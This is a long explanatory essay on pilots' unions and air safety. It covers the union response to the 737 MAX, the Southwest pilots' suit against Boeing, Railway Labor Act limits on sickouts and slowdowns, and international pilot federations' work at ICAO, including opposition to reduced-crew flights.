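By the time of the hearing, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it no longer depended on a single sensor. Carey welcomed the changes and said that APA's pilots had demanded many of them at the November meeting. That doesn't establish that Boeing made them because of the union, since any competent engineer would have proposed using a second sensor after a crash in which one faulty sensor had triggered the software.

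The union's more distinctive contribution concerned what pilots should do if MCAS failed anyway. Under the checklist, they were to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer and move the stabilizer by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit. If the stabilizer is pushing the nose down, the pilots have to pull back on the controls to hold the nose up. This moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer, and at high speed the resulting air loads can make the wheel very hard or even impossible to turn.

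Carey told Congress that the FAA discussed this checklist with US airlines and pilots' unions at a meeting on April 12, 2019. According to him, an FAA official said nobody had validated it since 1967, although Boeing had greatly modified the 737 since then. The official also raised concerns about the effort needed to turn the wheel and the loads on the elevators.

APA took up the problem in its comments to the FAA's Flight Standardization Board, which evaluates the training that pilots need for each type of aircraft. It asked for the checklists for recovering from an MCAS failure to be reviewed and improved, and for pilots to be trained in using them. Carey also doubted that Boeing's proposed training was adequate for pilots around the world. Airline pilots are well qualified to give this sort of advice. They can add to an engineer's calculations of the force on a wheel by explaining what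 it would be like to turn it while alarms are sounding and the ground is getting closer.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after about 20 months, and required pilots to train in a simulator first. The Allied Pilots Association had been right to question a return without better training. But Boeing had recommended simulator training in January 2020, and foreign regulators and victims' relatives had also been pressing the FAA, so the unions were not solely responsible for the result.

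Testimony by APA, the union for American's pilots, focused on the design, the checklist and training, while a lawsuit by SWAPA, the union for Southwest's pilots, sought money for its members. ALPA, which represents United's pilots, was not a party to that suit.

### The argument about foreign crews

Some commentators blamed the dead pilots, suggesting that better-trained crews, especially American ones, would have recognized the problem and switched off the stabilizer's motor. There was some evidence that a crew could survive the failure. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault.

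American unions could seem to encourage this view. They routinely argue that skilled, experienced pilots keep passengers safe, and APA's members called themselves the last line of defense. That argument could easily lead people to conclude that the crews in Indonesia and Ethiopia lacked skill. A critic could say that the unions were promoting their members' value at the expense of foreign colleagues who could no longer defend themselves.

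Carey rejected that inference, telling Congress that it was "presumptuous" to claim the accidents wouldn't have happened to US-trained pilots and that the facts didn't support the claim. He had trained pilots in Africa and called Ethiopian's training program and facilities world-class. Ethiopian also had a MAX simulator, which no US airline had. A simulator helps only if crews practice the right failure in it, but having one is some evidence that the airline wasn't careless about training.

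The unions also had an interest in blaming the design, as they do in most accidents, but good evidence from outside the unions supports them in this case. The House committee's report discusses a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. If a Boeing test pilot could respond that slowly, it was unreasonable to rely on a quick response from airline pilots who didn't know the system existed, whatever their nationality. Pilots' skill may have affected how long each crew had to recover, but an airliner shouldn't need an exceptional crew to survive the failure of one sensor.

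### The Southwest union's lawsuit

After the FAA grounded the MAX, Southwest canceled hundreds of flights, and its pilots lost work. SWAPA sued Boeing in a Texas state court for misrepresenting the aircraft and interfering with the union's relationship with Southwest. It sought the pilots' lost wages, which it put at millions of dollars, as well as its own lost dues and legal fees.

The union's central claim was that Boeing had misled it into accepting the MAX in the 2016 contract. "Had SWAPA known the truth about the 737 MAX aircraft in 2016", the union would never have agreed to fly the plane, according to the petition quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Southwest Airlines pilot union can sue over Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2025).

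Boeing replied that the Railway Labor Act barred the suit. Under that law, special arbitration boards settle disputes over the meaning of airline labor contracts, and state courts can't decide claims that depend on interpreting one. Boeing argued that a court would have to interpret the 2006 contract to decide whether any false statements had caused the union's losses. If that contract already required pilots to fly the MAX, Boeing said, the union gave up nothing by agreeing in 2016 to fly it.

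A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived the union's own claims. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the union on June 20, 2025, in an opinion attached to Boeing's *Application to the Hon. Samuel A. Alito, Jr. for an Extension* (2025). The court pointed out that the 2006 contract had been open for renegotiation since 2012, so even if it covered the MAX, the union didn't have to accept the aircraft in the next contract. The court could therefore consider, without interpreting the 2006 contract, whether Boeing's statements had persuaded the union to agree in 2016.

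The justices allowed SWAPA to pursue the claims of 8,794 pilots who had signed their rights over to it, although two of the nine dissented over the union's right to sue for its members. They did not decide whether Boeing had lied or whether the union had believed the company. *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit* (Brill, 2026) reports that on February 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined Boeing's request to intervene.

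SWAPA had won the right to continue, but it still had to connect Boeing's conduct to the pilots' pay. It had to show that Boeing's alleged statements led the union to sign the contract, and that the aircraft's design contributed to two crashes at foreign airlines, after which regulators grounded the aircraft and Southwest decided which flights to cancel. According to the Texas Civil Justice League, a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, federal courts had dismissed similar claims by flight attendants and pilots in two earlier Illinois cases because the plaintiffs couldn't establish this kind of connection.

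The case had moved to the Texas Business Court, where in June 2026 Judge Andrea Bouressa let the union revise its claims. The Texas Judicial Branch's *Southwest Airlines Pilots Assoc. v. The Boeing Co* (2026), a summary by court staff, explains that Texas plaintiffs must generally get a chance to correct a deficient claim before losing. Bloomberg Law's *Southwest Pilots Can Revise Contract Claims Against Boeing* (2026) reported that the union had until June 19 to do so.

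The revised version failed to persuade the judge on what looked like the most valuable part of the case. On September 28 she ruled that the alleged misconduct was not the legal cause of the lost earnings, lost dues and legal fees, according to the staff summary in the Texas Business Court's *Opinions*. Brewer (2026) reported in *Texas Biz Court Pares Southwest Union's Boeing Suit* that the pilots could now recover only direct damages.

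Direct damages would compensate the union's members for a worse contract than they had been led to expect, rather than for the flights Southwest later canceled. That claim was still pending after the September ruling. To win, SWAPA will probably have to show what it could have obtained from Southwest in 2016 if Boeing had told the truth. That could be higher pay or protection against a grounding, neither of which would have made the MAX safer.

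## Legal limits on refusing to fly for safety reasons

In early 2019, while the FAA still allowed the 737 MAX to carry passengers, a captain who distrusted the aircraft could decline to fly it. If the Allied Pilots Association (APA) had organized all of American Airlines' pilots to do the same, the airline could have asked a federal judge to order them back to work.

A captain who thinks an aircraft is unsafe has a legal duty not to take off in it. When hundreds of pilots refuse together, they can shut down an airline, and a judge will ask whether they are using the refusal to gain something.

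### Bargaining under the Railway Labor Act

An airline labor contract doesn't expire but becomes open to change on an agreed date. The National Mediation Board's *Mediation Overview & FAQ* describes the steps that follow:

1. One side formally notifies the other of the changes it wants, and they negotiate directly.
2. If they can't agree, either side can ask the National Mediation Board for a mediator. Mediation has no time limit, and the board can decide when and how often the two sides meet.
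3. When the board thinks more mediation is pointless, it offers arbitration, which either side may refuse.
4. After a refusal, the board releases both sides into a 30-day cooling-off period.
5. If they still haven't agreed after 30 days, the union may strike, and the airline may impose its own terms or temporarily stop flying.

If a strike threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transportation, the president can postpone it by appointing an emergency board. According to the National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Board Overview*, this generally delays a strike by 60 days. The board takes up to 30 days to recommend a settlement, and the two sides get another 30 to consider it. If they reject the recommendation, Congress can impose a settlement.

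The National Mediation Board says 97% of its mediation cases have ended without interrupting public service. That is good for passengers, but a case counts as a success by this measure even if the pilots spend years waiting for a new contract while working under the old one.

Until the process ends, neither side may change pay or working conditions on its own. The union also may not put economic pressure on the airline, and this ban covers much more than strikes. *US Airways, Inc. v. US Airline Pilots Association* (Conrad, 2011), a ruling against the pilots' union, lists earlier cases in which courts stopped slowdowns, sickouts, safety campaigns and joint refusals to work overtime. A single pilot may turn down voluntary overtime for any reason, but if the pilots agree that nobody will accept it, a court can treat that as a strike.

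The law also classifies disputes as "major" or "minor" by the kind of question they raise, not its importance. A union that wants shorter working days in its next contract has a major dispute and may eventually strike over it. A union that thinks the airline is breaking the limits in the current contract has a minor dispute, even if its members are exhausted. Minor disputes go to compulsory arbitration, and pilots may not strike over them.

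The Norris–La Guardia Act of 1932 generally prevents federal courts from ordering people back to work in a labor dispute, but courts make an exception to enforce the Railway Labor Act. In a major dispute, an airline can get an injunction without the usual showing that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The union must also make every reasonable effort to stop its members' unlawful action, whether or not the union started it. The D.C. Circuit (2019) called these injunctions rare when it upheld one against the unions that represented pilots at the cargo airline Atlas Air.

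### Stoppages over hijacking and dangerous cargo

Hijackings became common in the late 1960s. ICAO counts 151 hijackings and attempts between 1968 and 1970. In 1970 ALPA's board authorized a "suspension of service", in practice a strike, if anyone aboard an airliner was killed during a hijacking attempt.

In 1972 the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, called a worldwide 24-hour stoppage for June 19. It wanted better airport security and faster government action on anti-hijacking treaties, according to a BBC report reprinted by the Macau Daily Times. *Air strike in N.Z. “pointless”* (The Press, 1972) reported that the federation would call off the stoppage if the United Nations Security Council agreed to discuss the problem.

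According to the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the US airlines' trade association obtained a court order on June 18 that barred ALPA's pilots from joining the stoppage. It went ahead elsewhere. JTA's *Pilots Strike Against Air Piracy; Israel's Air Traffic Suspended for a Day* reported that Israel's airlines stopped flying for the day with their government's full support. Australian pilots declined to join. The British union withdrew its official backing after the government gave reassurances, but many of its members stayed home.

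The 1972 stoppage was probably not a disguised pay claim, since pilots and passengers faced the same danger. An editorial in Aviation Week's *July 3, 1972* (1972) praised it as a "warning shot" at agencies, airlines, airports and governments that had done too little. But the airlines that employed ALPA's members would have lost a day's business over treaties that only governments could ratify. The Railway Labor Act's procedure is designed for disputes that an airline and its employees can settle between themselves, so it was a poor fit for this one.

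ALPA's campaign against dangerous cargo was narrower. Improperly packed nitric acid had started a fire aboard Pan Am Flight 160, which crashed at Boston's Logan Airport. In 1973 ALPA launched Project S.T.O.P., short for Safe Transportation of People, and its members began refusing all hazardous cargo except critical items such as medicine. The next year the union gave pilots a checklist for deciding which cargo to accept.

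The campaign lasted until 1984, when the Transportation Department accepted international standards for dangerous goods that met the demands of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). ALPA presents this as a victory and mentions no court order against the refusals, though a union's own history might leave one out. Such a campaign might provoke less resistance than a strike because a pilot who rejects a drum of acid can still fly the passengers and the rest of the cargo. The exception for medicine also limited the harm to the public, and pilots had little to gain in pay or jobs.

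Under Project S.T.O.P., pilots could keep a shipment off an aircraft only if they knew what it contained. In 1988 an undeclared and badly packed chemical shipment caught fire on an American Airlines MD-80 and almost brought the aircraft down at Nashville. Removing undeclared cargo became ALPA's next priority.

### The national stoppage planned for 1981

In 1980, ALPA's board authorized a nationwide stoppage over concerns about airport certification, pilots' working hours, their medical standards and the use of cockpit voice recordings. That same year, pilots in uniform marched outside the White House to protest the Carter administration's record on air safety. Some of these complaints concerned passengers' safety, while others were at least as much about pilots' careers and privacy.

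ALPA canceled the stoppage in 1981 after Drew Lewis, President Reagan's transportation secretary, vaguely promised that the government would pay close attention to the union's safety concerns. Lewis also named a presidential task force on how many pilots new airliners needed, but it later decided against ALPA.

In 1982 the union's board authorized another possible stoppage, this time over working hours, and the FAA revised its limits on those hours in 1985. The Air Line Pilots Association says the revision followed several years of intense negotiations with the airlines and the FAA, so the threat of a stoppage was at most one reason for it.

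The union never had to test in court whether it could lawfully carry out either threat. After the 1972 order, it had good reason to expect the airlines to seek another. Threatening a stoppage can get officials' attention without grounding any flights, but if a union keeps making and withdrawing such threats, people will eventually stop believing them.

### The 1999 American Airlines sickout

American Airlines bought Reno Air, a small low-fare carrier, in December 1998 and planned to operate it separately for a time. American's pilots' union, APA, argued that its contract reserved all of the airline's flying for pilots on American's seniority list. American replied that the contract didn't have to apply to Reno Air immediately, and pointed out that it had handled another airline purchase the same way in 1987. The contract provided for fast arbitration of such questions, but the union declined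 to use it.

The day before a sickout began on February 6, 1999, the union's Los Angeles chairman emailed pilots to warn that colds and flu were common at that time of year and that the contract dispute was causing stress. The chairman described the union as "dedicated to safety" and suggested that most pilots were probably unfit to fly their next trip. Parker (2000) quotes the email in the appeals court's opinion in *American Airlines, Inc. v. Allied Pilots Association*.

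On February 10, Judge Joe Kendall issued a temporary order requiring the union to take all reasonable steps to end the sickout. About 2,300 pilots were on the sick list that evening and about 2,400 the next day, when American canceled almost 1,200 flights. By February 12, about one pilot in four was calling in sick, according to CBS News' *Pilots Union Held In Contempt*.

In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Allied Pilots Ass'n* (Kendall, 1999), the union first told the judge that the sickout was spontaneous, but one of its leaders then testified that the union had run a phone bank to encourage pilots to call in sick. Kendall also found that leaders had prepared members to ignore a court order by telling them that an injunction would apply to the union and its officers, not to individuals, and that no judge could decide whether a pilot was fit to fly.

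At a hearing on February 12, Judge Kendall made clear that he would find some of the defendants in contempt. That evening, APA's president asked pilots to clear the sick list. Almost 1,000 pilots came off it within 24 hours, which Kendall called a miraculous "mass healing".

A judge can't examine 2,400 pilots, and a court can learn almost nothing from a single sick call. But the pilots returned to work soon after their union president asked them to, which was strong evidence that many had not been ill, even without the testimony about the phone bank.

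The 10-day sickout led American to cancel about 6,600 flights, according to *Profile of the American Airlines' Pilot Sickout* by Cimini, a government economist. In April, Kendall ordered the union and its two top officers to pay the airline $45.5 million.

This was compensation for disobeying Judge Kendall's order, though newspapers called it a fine. Under the Railway Labor Act, as courts in that region interpret it, an airline can't collect damages for an illegal strike over a minor dispute. Kendall wrote that APA "would not owe a dime" if it had obeyed him. American lost more than $200 million overall, but Kendall counted only the losses from the two days of contempt, which he estimated at about $51 million. He then subtracted 11%, partly to allow for error in the estimate.

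The award was more than the union's total worth, which its officials put at about $38 million (CNN, *AA pilots fined $45.5M*, 1999). "You pay for what you break, even if you can't afford it," the judge said (Los Angeles Times, *Pilots Told to Pay $45 Million*). The appeals court upheld the award, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2001. White's *$45 million fine against pilots union upheld by US Supreme Court* (2001) criticized the outcome from the left.

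### The 2011 US Airways slowdown

The US Airways case was harder because the union had a real safety campaign. US Airways and America West had merged in 2005, but six years later their pilots still had no joint contract because they couldn't agree on how to combine their seniority lists. The "East" pilots, from the old US Airways, had used their majority to replace ALPA with a new union, the US Airline Pilots Association (USAPA). Many "West" pilots, from America West, distrusted USAPA and had sued it.

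In 2010 USAPA hired an outside company to survey pilots about safety. US Airways declined to cooperate, saying that pilots had answered an earlier internal audit unprofessionally. The expert in charge of the survey concluded that the airline's safety culture was "generally negative" and needed intervention. About 86% of the respondents were East pilots, so the survey was a poor guide to West pilots' opinions. But the expert was well qualified. America West had used her for a similar survey, and US Airways' safety publication had cited her work with approval.

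The union's safety committee then made videos that urged pilots not to fly when tired, not to let anyone rush them, and to think carefully before accepting aircraft with deferred repairs. Most of this advice would have been sensible at any airline. US Airways sued in July 2011, alleging that the union was using the advice to disguise a slowdown that had begun on May 1.

Conrad agreed, partly because of the union's other messages to its members. Its strike preparation committee had discussed safety culture in a message that called for "a concise and powerful statement" against unfair working conditions. The fatigue video predicted that poor hotels, a subject of the contract talks, would disappear if enough pilots acted on its advice. Under safety, a bulletin noted that the government counts a flight as late if it arrives 15 minutes or more behind schedule. Someone had also mailed a box of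 luggage tags from the union's headquarters. The tags read "SAFETY FIRST!" on one side and "I AM READY TO STRIKE" on the other.

Anonymous messages used the same slogans and were more direct. One told pilots to arrive 15 minutes late everywhere, and others threatened to publish the names of pilots who didn't participate. The union said it wasn't responsible for these messages, but the judge found that it had done almost nothing to discourage them.

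The airline also hired a statistician, who compared the pilots' behavior with earlier years:

| | Historical average | From May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| East flights with a maintenance write-up | 24% | 33% (week ending July 26) |
| East fatigue calls per month | 6.6 | 17 in May, 19 in June, 21 by July 25 |
| West fatigue calls per month | 5.1 | 3 in May, 5 in June, 1 by July 25 |
| East flights arriving on time | 79% | about 68%, after adjusting for weather and other factors |

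A maintenance write-up is a pilot's report of a fault. The statistician estimated the odds at about one in 800,000 that the increase in write-ups was due to chance.

This evidence rules out chance but not a sincere safety campaign. If a union persuades pilots to stop flying tired, fatigue calls should go up, and more so among East pilots, who supported the union, than among West pilots, who didn't trust it. The increase was also small enough, at 10 to 15 calls a month among thousands of pilots, that it could have come from people who had previously flown when they shouldn't have.

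Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Write-ups rose much faster at airports where US Airways had no mechanics of its own and a fault was therefore more likely to delay the flight. Three days before the deadline for a compulsory online training course, 897 pilots hadn't finished it, all but one of them East pilots. The airline found that 60% of the 897 had already completed 94% of the questions, and concern about safety doesn't obviously explain why they would leave the course almost finished.

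The judge found that the union had discouraged senior pilots from taking voluntary flights, but he rejected US Airways' figures for the effect as unreliable.

On September 28, 2011, the judge issued an injunction requiring the union to tell pilots to end any joint campaign of taxiing slowly, calling in fatigued, writing up every fault or refusing legally airworthy aircraft. He added that he didn't intend to interfere with captains' duty to keep passengers safe or to discourage good-faith safety efforts. The union argued that the order would make pilots work in unsafe conditions, but the judge rejected this argument in November (Gold, 2011, *Pilots Can't Use Safety Concerns To Drive Labor Suit*).

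USAPA later asked the court to lift the injunction, citing two years of good-faith compliance. US Airways objected that the request came just before new contract talks and that it suggested USAPA intended to resume the slowdown, according to a later document in *US Airways, Inc. v. US Airline Pilots Association*.

### Protection in other jobs and for whistleblowers

Most private-sector workers in the United States have more freedom than airline pilots to stop work together over a danger. Under the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not legally on strike, so a no-strike agreement doesn't prohibit the stoppage. The Railway Labor Act covers airlines and railroads instead.

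The protection applies only when a union has objective evidence of abnormal danger. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1974, in a case about coal miners who refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the mine's air flow. It ruled that an honest fear wasn't enough to justify breaking a no-strike obligation. APA might well have met that standard in November 2018, after the Lion Air crash and Boeing's admission that it had left MCAS out of the manuals. USAPA's complaints about hotels and pressure to depart on time probably would not have met it.

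AIR21, a law Congress passed in 2000, bars airlines from firing or otherwise punishing individual employees for telling the company or the government about suspected violations of federal aviation safety rules. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the airline to reinstate the employee with back pay. In 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

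AIR21 gives pilots less protection when the hazard they object to doesn't break any rule. At the US Airways hearing, one pilot testified that the airline had taken her off flying for 20 days because she refused an aircraft that was legal to fly but that she considered unsafe. Another said the airline had docked his pay after he declined a flight because of fatigue. The judge considered this testimony only briefly, because it wasn't the main issue, and decided that the evidence of a slowdown greatly outweighed it.

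### Whether the limits suppress real warnings

Those two pilots illustrate the best argument against the legal limits. An airline can pressure captains one at a time, while a union can tell all its members to be stricter about a recurring fault. If they do, write-ups and delays will rise suddenly, and the airline can later use the increase as evidence of an illegal slowdown.

Courts have treated a union's advice to "work safe" as a recognized signal for a slowdown. Contract talks can last for years, so a union may have few chances to issue a safety warning outside bargaining, and a cautious lawyer might advise its safety committee to say nothing.

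The sickout and the slowdown would have made real warnings less believable. An airline can't easily check whether a pilot is ill or tired, so sick leave and fatigue calls depend on trust. If pilots use them as a bargaining tactic, managers have good reason to demand proof the next time, which will hurt some pilots who really are unfit to fly. The pressure on colleagues at US Airways was also bad for safety, because a pilot who fears being shamed by other pilots isn't exercising independent judgment.

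On balance, the limits seem right for sickouts and slowdowns like these, because they leave a union free to publish its evidence, complain to the FAA and defend any captain who refuses a particular flight. A union can make its campaign more credible by keeping contract demands out of its safety messages and inviting the airline and the FAA to check its claims. USAPA tried to involve the airline in its survey, but its other messages made the campaign look like a bargaining tactic.

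The limits are harder to defend when a whole fleet may be dangerous and the regulator hasn't acted. For more than three months after APA confronted Boeing about MCAS, individual captains could refuse to fly the MAX, but a joint refusal would have risked an injunction. Only the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, could ground it for every US airline.

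## International pilot federations and global standards

The FAA can ground an aircraft in the United States, but American pilots also land at foreign airports and share airspace with foreign airlines. Governments agree on common rules for international flights through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Pilots try to influence those rules through the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

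National pilots' associations, including ALPA, founded the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) in London in 1948, soon after the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began its permanent work. IFALPA now represents well over 100,000 pilots in about 100 countries. It approved the standard "T" instrument layout and called the 1972 stoppage over hijacking, but most of its work is slower and happens at ICAO in Montreal.

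European Union countries share one set of aviation rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps to draft. So pilots' associations there have a second federation, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), to lobby on those rules in Brussels.

### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, most of them highly technical. They make up 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. A new standard or recommended practice usually takes about two years to develop.

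The idea for a new ICAO standard or recommended practice can come from a government, ICAO's staff or an international organization, according to *Making SARPs*, a guide by the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 members with technical backgrounds, decides whether to take it up. A panel of specialists from governments and international organizations then drafts the text.

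The commission reviews the draft and sends it to ICAO's 193 member states and to industry for comment. After considering the replies, it makes a final recommendation to the Council, a governing body of 36 elected states. The Council needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a standard.

Each state then has to write the standard into its own rules, since ICAO can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's license. A state may decline to follow the standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately of how its own rules differ, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. This is called filing a difference. States have no such duty for recommended practices.

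### What an observer can do

IFALPA takes part in ICAO's work as an observer. InterPilot (2016), the federation's magazine, described how IFALPA pilots join the panels, often with a technical officer from the federation's staff, and how the federation comments again when the draft goes out to states. These pilots draw on both IFALPA's policies and their own experience flying for airlines, and the other experts may find it hard to tell which of the two a comment reflects.

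Observers can also submit papers to the Assembly, the meeting of all member states that normally takes place every three years, or work through a friendly government. At the 2025 Assembly, IFALPA co-sponsored a paper presented by Singapore on ICAO's global safety plan.

IFALPA has no vote at any stage, so it can't block a standard that states want or force them to adopt one that it wants. The aircraft manufacturers' federation also submits papers, so pilots compete with manufacturers for the attention of the same officials.

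Events in April 2026 showed the difference between an observer and a state at ICAO. During the Iran war, IFALPA demanded in a position paper that captains have a final, "non-negotiable" right to refuse to fly over conflict zones. Hindustan Times' *Global pilots’ body says crews can refuse to fly over war zones* reported that, on the same day, ICAO's Council condemned Iran for violating its neighbors' airspace, after several Arab states had submitted a paper. The condemnation was the official position of a United Nations agency, while IFALPA's paper gave captains at Emirates or Qatar Airways no new legal right.

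### Cutrell's approach lights

A pilot landing in low cloud may see the ground only seconds before having to decide whether to continue. Approach lights extend outward from the end of the runway, so the pilot can see them before the runway and check that the aircraft is lined up with it. A few seconds is too little time to interpret an unfamiliar pattern of lights, so a pilot who flies to many countries could be safer with one mediocre pattern used everywhere than with several excellent ones.

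According to ALPA, Ernie Cutrell, the Pan American captain, developed the lighting pattern that ICAO made the world standard in 1953. As with airport certification, airports paid the cost and pilots gained no jobs. Governments could also test the lights themselves before agreeing to the standard.

### Safety data and prosecutors

Under ICAO's annex on accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. States may not use cockpit recordings, witness statements or some other records for anything else unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm it may do to future investigations. Another annex extends similar protection to voluntary safety reports. IFALPA and its members have long supported such rules, for the same reason that ALPA wanted immunity for pilots who reported near misses.

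The exception leaves a lot to national courts. In June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand turboprop hit a hill near Palmerston North, killing four people. Both pilots survived, and the police wanted the cockpit voice recording for a criminal investigation. The New Zealand Air Line Pilots' Association went to court to stop them, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 1997 that the police could obtain the recording with a search warrant. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001.

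No government is likely to exempt pilots entirely from criminal law, and victims' families would have good reason to object if one did. But pilots can't know in advance whether a court will make an exception for their accident, so even a rare prosecution may make other pilots less candid.

Employers can also discourage candor. The ECA surveyed 7,200 European pilots in the summer of 2026. Only 11.9% trusted their airline's fatigue reporting system, and 24.2% said they flew when unfit without reporting it, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but that probably doesn't fully explain such low trust.

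### Flying with fewer pilots

The federations' main current campaign is to keep two pilots in the cockpit. ALPA had earlier fought to keep a third, and lost.

On very long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), an airline could make some of these flights with only two pilots. Both would be in the cockpit for takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have only one pilot aboard, perhaps with help from the ground.

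*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how an eMCO flight would work. The autopilot must be on, the aircraft must have no serious faults, and the crew must expect no bad weather. The pilots discuss the state of the aircraft and what to do if something goes wrong, and then one of them goes to rest. In the version the researchers studied, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up fully and be briefed again. If trouble came sooner, the lone pilot would have to wake the other one and manage alone in the meantime.

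Pilots already do something similar for shorter periods. European guidance lets one pilot take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies.

### The case for reduced crews

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to look into single-pilot passenger planes, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to introduce reduced crews on long flights by 2025.

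In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022), the manufacturers' international federation, ICCAIA, argued to ICAO that existing technology, with new procedures and training, could make it safe for one pilot to fly during quiet parts of the cruise. Its reasons were that automation had reduced pilots' workload and the rate of fatal accidents, and that the latest airliners can stop a pilot from making some dangerous maneuvers. ICCAIA also expected such flights to help manage fatigue. It wanted ICAO to build agreement on how they would work and identify which ICAO standards stood in the way.

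European governments supported the request with their own paper. It pointed out that crews had shrunk since the early days of commercial aviation while flying had become safer, and it listed lower costs and a predicted pilot shortage among the reasons for the industry's interest.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks because navigators, radio operators and flight engineers mostly did specialized work that machines took over. The second pilot instead backs up the first, and can notice a mistake or take over from a colleague who collapses. The European paper partly conceded this, acknowledging that investigators can count the accidents attributed to pilots' errors but have little data on how many accidents pilots prevent.

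The savings are uncertain too. Rutten and colleagues expected no large economic benefit unless regulators also let two-pilot crews work longer days. The European Union's *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations* warned that more skilled pilots, ground support and redesigned cockpits could offset some of the savings.

### The federations' objections

IFALPA set out its technical objections in August 2025 in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper written with the international federations of transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA). The three federations argued that a pilot alone in the cockpit would have more work, become more tired and have nobody to catch mistakes or take over if they fell ill. New pilots would also spend less time learning from experienced colleagues.

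The federations doubted that eMCO would reduce fatigue. Sleep on an aircraft is often poor, and giving pilots a bed doesn't fix an airline's bad schedules. Dave Semanchik, an ALPA lawyer quoted by Francis (2025) in *RCO Update*, said other countries should adopt better rest rules rather than use fewer pilots.

In the ECA's 2026 survey, about 77% of the pilots who responded said they had briefly fallen asleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A manufacturer could argue that those pilots need more opportunities to rest during flights. The federations could reply that a pilot who nods off is much more dangerous when alone, and the evidence so far favors their argument.

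The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, objected to moving the second pilot to the ground. It warned that data links were too slow and too vulnerable to hackers, and that pilots in different places would find it harder to work together (FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*).

These are serious points, but the federations also have jobs to protect, and ALPA has promised to oppose reduced crews in any form or under any name. It's hard to see what evidence would change its mind. EASA requires a new arrangement to be at least as safe as a two-pilot crew, while IFALPA wants proof that it would be safer.

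### The European study

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study the idea. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They published their final report in June 2025.

One problem was noticing when a pilot had become incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle signs. The researchers found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a human colleague. Cabin crew could check the cockpit about every 15 minutes, but that might be far too late, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

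The lone pilot might also be half asleep. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because earlier research suggests that people can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

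The lack of cross-checking was another weakness. In one simulator session, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots need one about every two hours on average and the lone pilot might have to stay strapped in for 150 minutes.

Some results were more favorable to eMCO. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few pilots took part.

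EASA concluded that equivalent safety for eMCO "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It did not find that eMCO is dangerous. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study couldn't determine how well a future cockpit would work. It left the burden of proof on the manufacturers.

Aviation doctors raised similar medical concerns in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, *Aerospace Medicine and Human Performance*, July 2025), which ALPA later reprinted. Its lead author had also been a subcontractor on the EASA project, so the article isn't fully independent confirmation.

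According to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. After the study, it redirected its rulemaking toward "smart cockpits", technology that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness on two-pilot flights. It did not rule out using the resulting data to reconsider reduced crews later.

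### ICAO after the study

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) went to the ICAO Assembly in autumn 2025 expecting a dispute over extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies while the other rests during cruise. Supporters of eMCO didn't submit a paper. Jason Ambrosi, president of the US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), said they had held back because the pilots were too well prepared. The study by Europe's regulator is at least as good an explanation, since the regulator had just said that the evidence didn't show eMCO to be safe enough.

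Pilots' federations attend ICAO as observers without a vote, but they can have considerable influence by persuading governments that do vote. ALPA reported that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators had signed letters urging the Transportation Department to oppose reduced crews at ICAO.

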